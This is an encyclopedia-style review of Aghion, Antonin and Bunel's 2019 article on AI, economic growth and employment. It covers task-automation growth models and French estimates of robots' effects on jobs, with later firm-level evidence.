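# Aghion, Antonin and Bunel's "Artificial Intelligence, Growth and Employment: The Role of Policy" (2019)

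## What is the article, and what does it claim?

*Artificial Intelligence, Growth and Employment: The Role of Policy* (2019) is a 16-page economics article by Philippe Aghion, Céline Antonin and Simon Bunel about the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on economic growth and jobs. The authors argue that these effects depend "to a large extent on institutions and policies". They survey mathematical models of growth in which machines take over work from people, and then estimate how industrial robots affected employment in France between 1994 and 2014.

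In 2019 Aghion held posts at the Collège de France and the London School of Economics. Antonin worked at the OFCE, an economic research center at Sciences Po, and at the Collège de France. Bunel worked at INSEE, the French national statistical institute, and at the Paris School of Economics. Aghion is best known for a 1992 model, built with Peter Howitt, of creative destruction, the process in which a better product enters the market and the sellers of older ones lose out. Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for that theory, and Joel Mokyr received the other half (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth*, 2025).

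INSEE published the article on 18 December 2019 in its journal *Economie et Statistique / Economics and Statistics*, in a special issue for the journal's 50th anniversary. The French version, *Intelligence artificielle, croissance et emploi*, is a translation of the English original. In the issue's *Editorial*, INSEE's director general, Tavernier (2019), describes the journal as an academic one with anonymous peer review, whose papers do not necessarily reflect the institute's views. Tavernier regrets that people who argue over a paper still often call it "an Insee study".

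### The two halves

The first half of the article is about growth. The authors argue that AI can speed up growth by replacing labor, which is in limited supply, with capital, which an economy can keep accumulating. This applies to research as well as to the production of goods and services. But AI may also slow growth if competition policy lets a few dominant firms discourage others from innovating.

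The second half is about employment. The authors study French local labor markets with a method that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had used on the United States. They find that robots reduced employment and that less educated workers fared worst. This suggests to them that poor labor market and education policies reduce the good that AI could do for employment.

Aghion and colleagues call the article a "survey paper". That description fits the first half, where every model comes from earlier work, some of it Aghion's own. It fits the second half less well because the French estimates are new. The thesis therefore rests on theory that other papers set out at length and on regressions that take up a few pages. The authors do not yet connect the two, but in their conclusion they name doing so as the natural next step.

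### The terms

In this literature, automation means using machines for tasks that workers used to do. A task is a single piece of work that contributes to output, such as welding a seam or checking an invoice. An occupation consists of many tasks, so machines can take over several of them without eliminating the occupation. Much of the disagreement over job losses comes from this difference between automating tasks and eliminating occupations.

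The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital. When a machine replaces a worker, money once paid as wages goes to the machine's owner, so automation on its own tends to raise the capital share. Whether it has done so in practice is less clear. Cohen (2019), in *Times have changed*, the preface to the anniversary issue, notes that the labor share has fallen in many rich countries, partly because of "superstar" firms that employ few people for what they produce. For France, the measured change depends heavily on the starting year and on how statisticians treat income from property.

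The authors use an employment-to-population ratio of 0.64 for 2014, meaning that 64 in every 100 people had a job. Economists often prefer this ratio to the unemployment rate when they study automation, because the unemployment rate excludes people who lose a job and then stop looking for another.

### Robots in place of AI

The authors define AI as the capability of a machine to imitate intelligent human behavior, and they treat it as the fourth wave of automation. The steam engine brought the first three waves' beginning in the 18th century, followed by the combustion engine in the early 20th century and semiconductors and computing in the 1970s and 1980s. Most of the growth models accordingly represent AI as a rise in the share of tasks that machines perform. The equations do not distinguish it from earlier forms of automation, except where the authors consider the automation of research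 itself.

The employment half needs this continuity because AI was in its infancy in 2019 and, the authors write, "empirical job data with hindsight are not available yet". They needed an earlier kind of automation with a record long enough to study. Economists had tried computers and automation patents, and by the late 2010s many had settled on industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, collects sales figures from robot producers worldwide, and researchers can use them to work out the stock of robots by country and industry from 1993 on. The IFR counts a machine as an industrial robot only if it is automatically controlled, reprogrammable and able to move in three or more axes. This definition is the same for every industry, but it excludes a good deal of automation, including the automatic teller machine, which the authors note replaces human labor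 just as a robot does.

Evidence about robots may be a poor guide to AI if AI differs from earlier waves of automation. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel give some reason to think it does in *On the Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Growth and Employment*, a reworked version of the article written for BBVA OpenMind, the publishing project of the Spanish bank BBVA. They write that AI "goes one step further" than earlier waves because it automates tasks, such as driving or giving medical advice, that people thought no machine could ever do. They add that it is "impossible for now to deliver a serious message" about AI's potential effect on employment.

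*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, adds to this doubt. It uses scores that other researchers derived from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. The scores are highest for occupations that involve writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service, and lowest for those that involve operating machinery and other manual work. Industrial robots do work such as welding and lifting, so the workers they compete with are mostly not the ones whose tasks a language model can do. Findings about who loses from robots, in particular that less educated workers do, may therefore not hold for AI.

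### The job-loss debate before 2019

Economists had argued about machines and work for decades before this article. In the 1990s, many of them attributed a widening wage gap to rising demand for skilled workers, because computers made those workers more productive. After 2003, a different explanation became dominant, that machines take over routine tasks. Medium-skilled jobs declined while high- and low-skilled jobs grew. Legal writing, truck driving, medicine and selling still looked safe because they were not routine.

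Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, dropped that assumption and estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, which became the best-known number in the debate. They used data on 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation requires of a worker. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labeled the 70 occupations they felt surest about, giving a 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of the occupation's tasks and a 0 if not. They then picked nine O*NET variables, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, to measure three "engineering bottlenecks" where machines were still weak (perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence). They trained a statistical classifier to predict the 70 labels from these variables, and used it to estimate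 a probability of automation for all 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of employment in occupations with a probability above 0.7. Another 33% of employment was in occupations with a probability below 0.3, and 19% was in between.

The classifier reproduced the hand labels well, scoring almost 0.9 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the researchers' labels were consistent, but not that they were correct, because the automation in question had not happened yet.

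Frey and Osborne's 47% is the share of employment that machines could replace over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". Newspapers and politicians have often read it as a forecast of lost jobs, but Frey and Osborne write in their section on limitations, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They also concede there that they ignore future wages and the price of machines, and that they miss the variation within an occupation when a machine takes over some of its tasks and frees the worker for others.

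*Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) addresses that last gap. People with the same job title can do different tasks, and a bookkeeper who mostly enters figures is much easier to replace with software than one who mostly explains them to clients. Using detailed data on tasks, Arntz and colleagues found that 9% of US jobs were at high risk, compared with 38% before they allowed for differences within occupations. The 38% is the proper baseline, although writers usually compare the 9% with Frey and Osborne's 47%. Even from that lower baseline, the correction removes about three quarters of the jobs at risk.

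Aghion and colleagues report both numbers, but their deeper objection is that Frey and Osborne's method leaves out general equilibrium, the way wages, prices and the number of jobs adjust to one another. A machine that could do a job may cost more than the worker, especially if wages fall in response, and other activities may grow and hire displaced workers. They cite a 2019 paper by Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning, which uses a very general model to conclude that new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. The objection applies equally to the 9%, because a count of exposed jobs, however careful, does not measure how many people will be out of work.

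Researchers have since checked what happened to the occupations that both figures concern. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* covered about a decade in 21 countries and found that employment had grown in all of them. However, it grew by only 6% in high-risk jobs, compared with 18% in low-risk ones. The employment rate of less educated workers did not fall relative to that of other groups, largely because there were fewer such workers than before. This is at least compatible with the importance Aghion and colleagues attach to education.

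Broady and colleagues did a similar exercise for 70 US occupations between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, while low-risk occupations did better. Wages rose in all three groups. A single occupation can shift these averages considerably, because they appear to give every occupation the same weight however few people work in it. Employment of photographic models rose by 131%, and without them the high-risk group's average decline is also about 6%, like that of the moderate-risk group. The period also includes the pandemic. Frey and Osborne's ranking seems to have partly predicted which jobs would do worse, but nothing close to half of all employment has disappeared.

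### What the article leaves out

Despite its title, the article contains little about policy, and it does not measure the effect of any policy. The French regressions relate the change in local employment to robots, with controls for computing equipment, imports, the makeup of the population, the mix of industries and the region. They include no variables for training programs, dismissal rules, unemployment benefit levels or merger decisions. The authors infer that education policy matters because robots did more harm to workers with less schooling. This is a reasonable guess, and they present it as one ("this suggests").

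Their recommendations are correspondingly general. They say governments should raise the level of education, promote continuous training and rethink competition policy. They also warn against "inappropriate" labor market policies but don't specify any reform, so it is unclear whether they mean hiring and firing rules, support for the unemployed, or something else.

The authors also discuss inequality only briefly. They compare employment effects across four levels of education among people aged 25 to 54. They give no French results for wages, income or wealth, although Acemoglu and Restrepo had estimated wage effects for the United States. They acknowledge that economists are "still at an early stage" in understanding how these technologies affect welfare, and leave the effects on consumption and well-being to future research.

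The reworked version came out in February 2020 in BBVA OpenMind's *Work in the Age of Data*, a free collection of 16 articles, and the authors say it "borrows unrestrainedly" from the original. The thesis and the French robot estimates are the same. The authors are more specific about competition, blaming the lack of rules on mergers and acquisitions and the lack of any obligation for superstar firms to share their data. They also add early results from a new project with the economist Xavier Jaravel, which follows individual French plants. Plants that automated went on to employ more people, and plants that automated less were more likely to close. The authors call this business stealing, and it means one would look for the lost jobs at competitors that did not automate instead.

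## How could AI raise economic growth?

The growth models in the article are all based on the idea that machines can substitute for scarce labor. They differ mainly in what happens to the tasks that people still do.

### Zeira's model

The article begins with a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Output comes from many tasks. Workers do a task until someone automates it, and from then on one unit of capital does what one unit of labor did. If α is the share of tasks that machines do, total output is

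Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is the stock of capital, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology.

Suppose technology improves at a rate g_A. This raises output directly. The economy then invests part of the extra output in more machines, which raises output again, and this second effect is stronger the more tasks machines can do. In the long run, output per person grows at

g = g_A / (1 − α)

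If technology improves at a rate g_A of 1% a year and machines do a third of the tasks, output per person grows by 1.5% a year. If machines do half of the tasks, it grows by 2% a year with the same g_A.

In a 2024 talk, transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *The Growth and Employment Effects of AI* (2024), Aghion used this formula to argue that AI raises growth in two ways. It raises α by automating the production of goods and services, and g_A by helping researchers find new ideas. If α rose from a third to a half and g_A from 1% to 1.2%, growth would reach 2.4%.

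However, α is also the capital share, so the change that lifts growth from 1.5% to 2% also raises that share from 33% to 50%. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, but the capital share and the growth rate in the United States were both fairly stable for most of the 20th century. Zeira's model cannot explain this stability, which economists call one of the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor.

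### New tasks for workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2016 explanation is that workers gain new tasks about as fast as they lose old ones. In their model, tasks lie along a line from simple to complex. Machines do the tasks below a certain point and people do the rest. Innovators can move that point up by automating more tasks, or add new, more complex tasks at the top, which only people can do at first. The oldest tasks drop out at the bottom.

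Automation and the invention of new tasks for labor balance each other. If automation moves faster, labor becomes cheaper, and inventing tasks that use labor becomes more profitable. Under reasonable assumptions, this returns labor's share of income to its earlier level.

Aghion and colleagues have two objections to this model. First, technical progress makes labor more productive but not capital, even after machines have taken over a task. In the model, automated processes eventually give way to new labor-intensive ones, and the authors find it "difficult to conceive of concrete examples" of this. Second, the capital share stays constant only if new tasks for people keep arriving.

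The first objection is a good one against this particular setup, but new tasks could add to the old ones without replacing them. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel mention in a footnote that David Hémous and Morten Olsen built such a model, and that its predicted fall in the labor share matches the US decline. The second objection is about a fact that economists would have to measure. Aghion and his coauthors say that their employment section will challenge it, but an estimate of jobs lost to robots in a local area does not count the new kinds of work that appear there or elsewhere.

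### Baumol's cost disease

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), a chapter that supplies most of the article's theory, Aghion, Jones and Jones model growth without new tasks. They assume that tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. A hospital with ten times as many scanners and the same number of nurses cannot treat ten times as many patients.

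The parameter ρ measures how well one task can substitute for another. It is negative when tasks are complements, and the more negative it is, the less well they substitute. If ρ = −1 in an economy with equal amounts of capital and labor, where machines do half of the tasks, even an unlimited supply of machines would only double output, because the other half of the tasks would still depend on the same number of workers.

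Under Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967, overall growth depends increasingly on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". For example, farming became far more productive, so food became cheap, but people did not eat proportionally more. Farming's share of spending fell, and the share of slowly improving work, including many services, rose.

The same effect can keep the capital share from rising. If β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, then

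capital share / labor share = (β / (1 − β))^(1−ρ) × (K / L)^ρ

The first part grows as machines take over more tasks, as in Zeira's model. The second part shrinks as capital accumulates, because ρ is negative and what machines make becomes cheaper. Suppose ρ = −1 and β rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so that the first part rises from 1 to 2.25. If capital per worker also rises from 1 to 2.25, the second part falls to 1/2.25. The two changes cancel out, and capital and labor still get half of income each. If capital per worker rises only to 1.5, the capital share rises to 60%.

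For automation to raise output, capital must also be plentiful enough that each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labor. In this example, moving β from 0.5 to 0.6 raises output by about 13% if there are 2.25 units of capital per worker, but would lower it by about 4% if there were only one.

Aghion, Jones and Jones then let automation continue forever, with machines taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In their simulation, nearly all tasks end up automated, but growth is steady and workers still earn about two thirds of income, because the few tasks they still do are essential and expensive. For this to happen, automation must not go too fast and must be the only kind of technical progress. Aghion, Jones and Jones call the second condition "too extreme", since machines also get better. The 2019 article instead lets A grow at a constant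 rate. Growth can still become steady, but the capital share falls toward zero, so the model does not reproduce the stable shares it was meant to explain.

If machines eventually do every task, labor no longer limits production and output is A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines. Output then grows at the rate g_A + sA − δ, where g_A is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output that the economy invests and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. With g_A at 1%, s at 20%, δ at 5% and A at 0.5, growth is 6% a year, and it rises to 16% once A has doubled. Growth keeps accelerating, although output remains finite at every date.

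### Automating research

AI may also do some of the work of finding new ideas, which the article's authors consider closer to "what AI is all about". To isolate this effect, Aghion, Jones and Jones assume that only people produce goods and services, while people and machines share the tasks of research. New ideas then arrive at the rate

new ideas per year = A^φ × research effort

Here A is the stock of knowledge, and φ describes how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the search for more. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, which equals research effort divided by A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, the denominator grows as knowledge accumulates, so fixed research effort produces slower and slower growth. To keep growth at a steady rate g, research effort has to grow at (1 − φ) × g.

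Normally this requires more and more researchers. Automation can take their place. Suppose the number of researchers is fixed and machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining human tasks every year. With θ at 1%, the same people have 1% fewer tasks to cover, so each task gets 1% more attention. There are also fewer human tasks left to hold up the rest, which adds another 1% when ρ = −1. Effective research effort therefore grows by 2% a year. If φ is 0.5, knowledge and output per person grow by 2% / 0.5 = 4% a year. The general formula is

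g = −((1 − ρ) / ρ) × θ / (1 − φ)

This growth lasts only while automation continues. If AI took over some research tasks and then no more, the economy would be richer than it would otherwise have been, but its long-run growth rate would return to what it was, provided φ is below 1.

The article equates decreasing returns to knowledge with φ > 0, which is a mistake, or at least a confusing shorthand, because decreasing returns in this equation mean φ < 1. With φ = 1.2, for example, the formula would give growth of −10% a year, which makes no sense. The original chapter uses φ > 0 for two other purposes. It ensures that capital grows faster than effective research labor, so that people remain the bottleneck, and it is the condition for a singularity when no human tasks are left. Both the steady-growth formula and the singularity therefore apply when φ is between 0 and 1.

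### Why full automation gives a singularity

Once machines do all research tasks, research effort depends on the stock of capital, so a limited supply of human researchers no longer slows growth. More knowledge raises output, the economy invests part of that output in more machines, and the machines produce more knowledge.

A simplified version, in which capital equals knowledge, shows why output becomes infinite. The growth rate of knowledge is A^φ, which rises as A rises. With φ = 0.5, each doubling of knowledge takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the second takes about 7 and the third 5, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 34 years. Aghion, Jones and Jones prove that output also becomes infinite in finite time in the full model, where capital and knowledge are separate quantities. If φ were zero, doublings would not keep getting shorter,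 and there would be no singularity.

Output cannot actually become infinite, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. How much automation a singularity requires depends on ρ. When tasks are complements, a singularity cannot happen as long as people still do any fixed fraction of them. In a version of the model where tasks substitute for each other as easily as in Zeira's, a singularity can happen even if people still do some tasks.

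Even when tasks are complements, the limit can be very high. With ρ = −1 and machines doing 90% of research tasks, enough capital could raise research effort to 100 times what the same researchers could achieve alone. With ρ = −4, the limit is about 18 times. The models therefore allow a long period of fast growth before the remaining human tasks slow it again, but whether such a period occurs depends on parameter values that can't be derived from the theory.

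Growth had not accelerated in this way by 2019. Baumol's cost disease could explain that, but not why US productivity growth had declined since 2005. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel attribute the decline to superstar firms that discourage others from innovating.

### Aghion's estimates

The 2019 article does not forecast how much growth AI will add. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) does so for the next decade, using two methods. The first compares AI with earlier technologies. If AI matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points, and if it matched that of computers in the United States around 2000, by 0.8 points.

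The second way uses a formula that Acemoglu applied earlier that year. It multiplies four numbers to calculate the ten-year gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined amount of labor and capital.

| Input | Range | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 0.185 to 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 0.23 to 0.80 | 0.50 |
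| Average labor cost savings | 0.27 to 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Labor share, adjusted for exposure | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% to 12.4% | 6.8% |

The chosen values give a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year over ten years, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. Acemoglu's estimate was 0.07. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that the two papers use the same formula and differ only in their inputs.

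Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points a median estimate, but it uses the top of their range for cost savings and a value near the top of their range for the share of tasks exposed to AI. The middle of every range would give about 0.43 points. The exposure share affects the estimate most. It comes from a study of the abilities jobs require, while studies of tasks found less than 20%. With 20% exposure and everything else unchanged, the estimate falls to about 0.23 points.

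Aghion has since raised this figure. In a video speech to a Shanghai conference in September 2026, reported in Caixin's *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI’s Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion* (2026), he added at least 0.4 percentage points a year for AI's contribution to new ideas, bringing the total to about 1.08. This would be a large change for France, since Aghion and Bunel put the country's potential productivity growth at 0.5% a year.

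Only the 0.68 estimate comes from the 2024 paper. Aghion and Bunel left the effect on ideas to future research and called its size "difficult to quantify". Chen's (2026) report on the same speech for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点*, attributes both estimates to work by Aghion and colleagues but gives no method for the 0.4. Until a derivation is published, the 0.4 deserves less confidence than the 0.68, which is itself uncertain.

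In the research model, raising growth by 0.4 points would require machines to take over an extra 0.1% of the remaining research tasks each year if ρ = −1 and φ = 0.5, as in the example above. If φ is instead −1, which means that discoveries make later ones harder to find, the extra share would have to be 0.4%. Both figures seem small, but they are long-run rates, and a new research tool may take years to affect production.

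Aghion also predicted in Barcelona in June 2026 that AI's contribution to innovation would still add 0.3 points a year after the first ten years, according to Ara's *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring one percentage* (2026). In the model with φ below 1, a one-time improvement in research tools would not have this lasting effect, so AI would have to keep taking over research tasks.

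### How tight are the bottlenecks?

Other estimates from 2026 are of a similar size. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 US industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. The gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work. Their model allows for the Baumol's cost disease that such uneven gains cause.

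Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) study past productivity growth and treat AI as an improvement in the method of innovation. They find that software products and software research contributed half of the 2% average yearly growth in US labor productivity between 2017 and 2024, and conclude that AI is already affecting the official figures. But software is a much broader category than AI, and most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the result provides little evidence of how much language models have sped up research.

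Some people in the AI industry expect far more. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but expect long delays before it affects the economy.

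Economists who model the bottlenecks disagree about how much they matter. In a preliminary paper, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that, within individual tasks, machines' productivity in the United States has historically grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. In their account, automation helps mostly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve faster. The tasks that stay with people therefore slow growth, even when AI automates both production and research. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

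Which of them is closer to the truth depends on the slowest parts of research. Aghion and Bunel give the example of GNoME, an AI system that can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to make and test each promising one.

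## Did robots and AI reduce employment in France?

The growth models describe how machines take over tasks, but they don't estimate how many people lose their jobs as a result. Aghion and colleagues compare local areas to study this. If robots destroy jobs, employment should have done worse in places whose industries installed many of them.

### The 2019 design

The IFR doesn't count French robots by area, so Aghion, Antonin and Bunel estimate each area's exposure from the industries people worked in there. For each industry, they calculate the increase in French robots between 1994 and 2014 per 1,000 workers employed in 1994. They then add up the results, weighting each industry by its share of local employment in 1994. Suppose carmakers added 40 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry added any. An area with 10% of its workers in car plants would have an exposure of 4, and an area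 with 1% would have 0.4.

The areas are 297 employment zones, within which most of the labor force lives and works. Average exposure was 1.16 robots per 1,000 workers, a quarter of the German figure of 4.64. Exposure was high in the industrial northeast, Normandy and eastern Brittany, and close to zero in much of the south.

Aghion, Antonin and Bunel then relate exposure to the change in each zone's employment-to-population ratio between 1990 and 2014. They control for the education and age of the population, the region and the broad mix of industries. They build two more indexes in the same way as the robot index, one for computing equipment and one for net imports from China and Eastern Europe. Without the import index, one could mistake jobs lost to Chinese competitors for jobs lost to robots.

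Controls cannot capture every problem that might lead a French industry both to buy robots to cut costs and to close plants. Robots and job losses would then go together even if the robots did not cause the losses. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel therefore use robot installations in the same industries in Germany, Denmark, Spain, Italy, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom as an instrumental variable, and keep only the part of French exposure that these installations predict. A purely French problem should not affect robot purchases in Sweden, for example. They build the instrument with employment data from 1978, which the robots of the 1990s cannot have influenced. But a shock that hit an industry across Europe would still bias the result.

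### 10.7 jobs per robot

The table gives the estimated change in the employment-to-population ratio, in percentage points, for each additional robot per 1,000 workers.

| Controls | Ordinary regression | Instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.090 | −1.317 |
| Computing equipment and imports | −0.749 | −1.010 |
| All | −0.398 (not significant) | −0.686 |
| All, without the two most exposed zones | −0.430 (not significant) | −0.986 |

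With all the controls, only the instrumental variable estimate is statistically significant, so the main result depends on the instrument. The instrumental variable estimate is also larger than the ordinary regression estimate in every row. One possible reason is that French industries bought robots when business was good, which would make an ordinary regression understate the harm to employment.

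To turn −0.686 into jobs, the authors use the 2014 ratio of 0.64. At that ratio, 1,000 workers correspond to 1,000 / 0.64, or about 1,560 people. A fall of 0.686 percentage points among them is 10.7 jobs:

0.686/100 × 1,000/0.64 = 10.7

France had about 20,000 more robots in 2014 than in 1994. At 10.7 jobs lost per robot, that implies a loss of 214,000 jobs, but this estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around −0.686 runs from about −0.21 to −1.16, which corresponds to a loss of 3 to 18 jobs per robot, or roughly 70,000 to 360,000 jobs in total.

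Acemoglu and Restrepo's original study covered 722 US commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. In their 2017 draft, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the employment-to-population ratio by 0.37 points, or 6.2 jobs per robot, and lowered wage growth by 0.73%. When Aghion, Antonin and Bunel also end their period in 2007, their estimate of the employment loss in France falls to 0.438 points, or about 6.8 jobs per robot.

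The published 2020 version of the US study finds smaller effects. According to Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Automation on Labor Demand*, it estimates that employment falls by 0.2 points and wage growth by 0.42%, but still that each robot replaces six workers. Under the method used for the French estimate, 0.2 points is only about three workers per robot. The figures differ because the six counts losses within an area, while the 0.2 allows for the benefits that trade brings to other areas. The French estimate of 10.7 workers per robot leaves out those benefits, so it should be compared with the six.

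Results from other countries vary. The 2022 survey reports a loss of three to four jobs per robot in six European countries, but no effect on total employment in Germany, where exposure to robots was four times as high as in France.

The authors also plot separate estimates of the effect by education for people aged 25 to 54. The effect is most negative for those without a CAP or BEP, the French vocational certificates, and less negative for those with one. It is not statistically significant for people with a high school diploma, and it is positive but also not significant for college graduates. The authors do not report a test of whether the groups differ from one another.

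### Problems with the estimate

Aghion, Antonin and Bunel raise two problems themselves, apart from the narrow definition of a robot. First, the index assumes that an industry has the same number of robots per worker everywhere, but car plants in one zone may have many robots while those in another have few.

The second problem is that the car industry has about half of all French robots, so exposure largely measures how many people in a zone made cars in 1994. Carmakers were also moving production elsewhere in these years, and a zone that lost its plant for that reason would appear to have lost jobs to robots. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel drop Poissy and Belfort-Montbéliard-Héricourt, two centers of car production, and the estimate becomes larger, so these two extreme cases do not drive the result. But many of the other 295 zones also have car plants, and the same problem applies to them.

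In the 2022 survey, Aghion, Antonin and Bunel reanalyzed the 2019 data with Xavier Jaravel. When they added a single control for manufacturing's share of local employment, the estimate became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant. Factories were cutting jobs for many reasons, so zones with a lot of manufacturing could have done badly even without robots.

However, the estimate is significant again with several other combinations of controls. When Aghion and colleagues control for the local share of cars, rubber and food, the three industries with 74% of French robots, the estimate stays large and negative but is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They conclude that the results are "sensitive to the choice of controls" because so few industries provide the variation. The regression covers 297 zones, but the IFR data cover only 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing,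 so there is much less independent evidence than the number of zones suggests.

Aghion, Antonin and Bunel add in a footnote that this design cannot measure the effect on the whole country. This undercuts the 214,000 figure, because the regression only compares zones, and multiplying a gap between zones by the national number of robots does not give a national job loss. If robots make cars cheaper and people everywhere spend the savings on other things, every zone gains jobs and the comparison does not pick them up. If work moves from a factory in one zone to a factory in another, the comparison counts it twice, as a loss in the first and a gain in the second, although France has lost no jobs overall.

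### Firms that automate hire more

A month after the robot article came out, the same four economists published the first draft of *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (2020). It studied French manufacturing firms and plants directly and found, contrary to the robot article, that 1% more automation raised employment by 0.28%.

In the December 2021 version, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2021) use three measures of automation: the value of industrial equipment on a firm's balance sheet, the electricity that a plant's production motors consume, and imports of 489 categories of industrial machines. They identify years in which the growth of a firm's equipment was in the top tenth of all changes, and compare the firm's employment with that of other firms in the same narrow industry. For each 1% of additional equipment, employment is about 0.2% higher immediately and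 0.4% higher after ten years. The firms had been growing at similar rates before the purchase.

A firm may still buy machines and hire people because it has just won a large order. To deal with this, "Artificial Intelligence, Growth and Employment" looks at firms that import machines. Suppose one firm buys 80% of its imported machines from Italy and another buys 20% there. If Italian machines become better or cheaper, the first firm gains more reason to automate than the second, regardless of its own sales. The paper infers such improvements from how well foreign suppliers sell in other European countries. With this method, employment is estimated to rise by about 0.43% for each 1% increase in automation.

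The effect is positive even for unskilled industrial workers, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 results by education. By 2017, low-skill employment had still fallen by about 33% at firms that automated more in the late 1990s and by about 45% at firms that automated less. Automation may have slowed the decline, or healthier firms may have bought more machines, and this simple comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

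### Business stealing

Business stealing could explain how robots can reduce employment in an area while the firms that automate grow. A firm that automates can lower its prices and take customers from its rivals. For example, one of two factories with 100 workers each might automate and grow to 110, while the other loses orders and shrinks to 85. A study comparing them would find a gap of 25 jobs, although the first gained only 10 and together they lost 5. If the second factory were in Germany, employment in France would rise by 10.

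The industry results fit this explanation. *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, the new version of the paper published in June 2022, puts the effect of a 1% increase in automation at 0.37% for a firm and 0.93% for an industry. But the industry effect of investing in machines is significant only where import competition is strong. Where French firms mostly compete with one another, some firms' gains seem to offset others' losses. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) report the same pattern in the INSEE working paper version. This pattern is also why they doubt that a tax on robots in one country would protect jobs there.

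Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found a similar split when they studied French firms that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. Hours worked at these firms rose by 5.4% or 10.9%, depending on whether the estimate gives larger firms more weight. Their competitors lost output and employment, and these losses were large enough that robot adoption was associated with lower overall employment.

This last result is less favorable than the industry results of Aghion and colleagues, perhaps because it concerns different machines. Industrial equipment makes up 55% of the capital in French manufacturing and includes many machines that help workers without replacing them. Aghion and colleagues cite an estimate that robots account for less than 0.3% of all spending on equipment. They later replaced "automation" in their title with "modern manufacturing capital", which describes more accurately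 what they had measured.

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital*, provide the best evidence that the way automation is measured affects the result. They find that commuting zones with more investment in machines gained both jobs and wages. The 2019 article also compares local areas, so switching from areas to firms cannot be the only reason the estimated effect changes sign. Either the kind of machine or the use of detailed manufacturing data instead of national robot counts must also matter. Together, these studies make it unlikely that investment in machinery in general reduced French manufacturing employment. The evidence on robots alone is weaker and points toward a loss.

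### French firms that adopted AI

*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to AI. It compares 232 French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 with 636 that did not. Employment and sales at the adopting firms grew by about 5% relative to the other firms after adoption.

The adopters had more employees to begin with, 108 on average compared with 35 at the other firms, and 33% of their workers were highly skilled, compared with 16%. Aghion and colleagues follow each firm over time and compare it with others in the same broad sector, so a constant difference in size does not bias the result. But large firms with skilled workers may have coped better with the pandemic, which arrived in the middle of the period. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that such shocks could affect the estimate.

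AI's effect on employment depends on what a firm uses it for. In the occupations that researchers consider easiest to replace, employment grew overall. It rose when firms used AI for production or computer security, and fell slightly when they used it for administration. Bunel sounded less optimistic at an April 2026 hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Effets structurels prévisibles de l’intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l’emploi* (2026). He told the deputies that the jobs directly targeted by this older generation of AI had declined, while firms using it had added other jobs.

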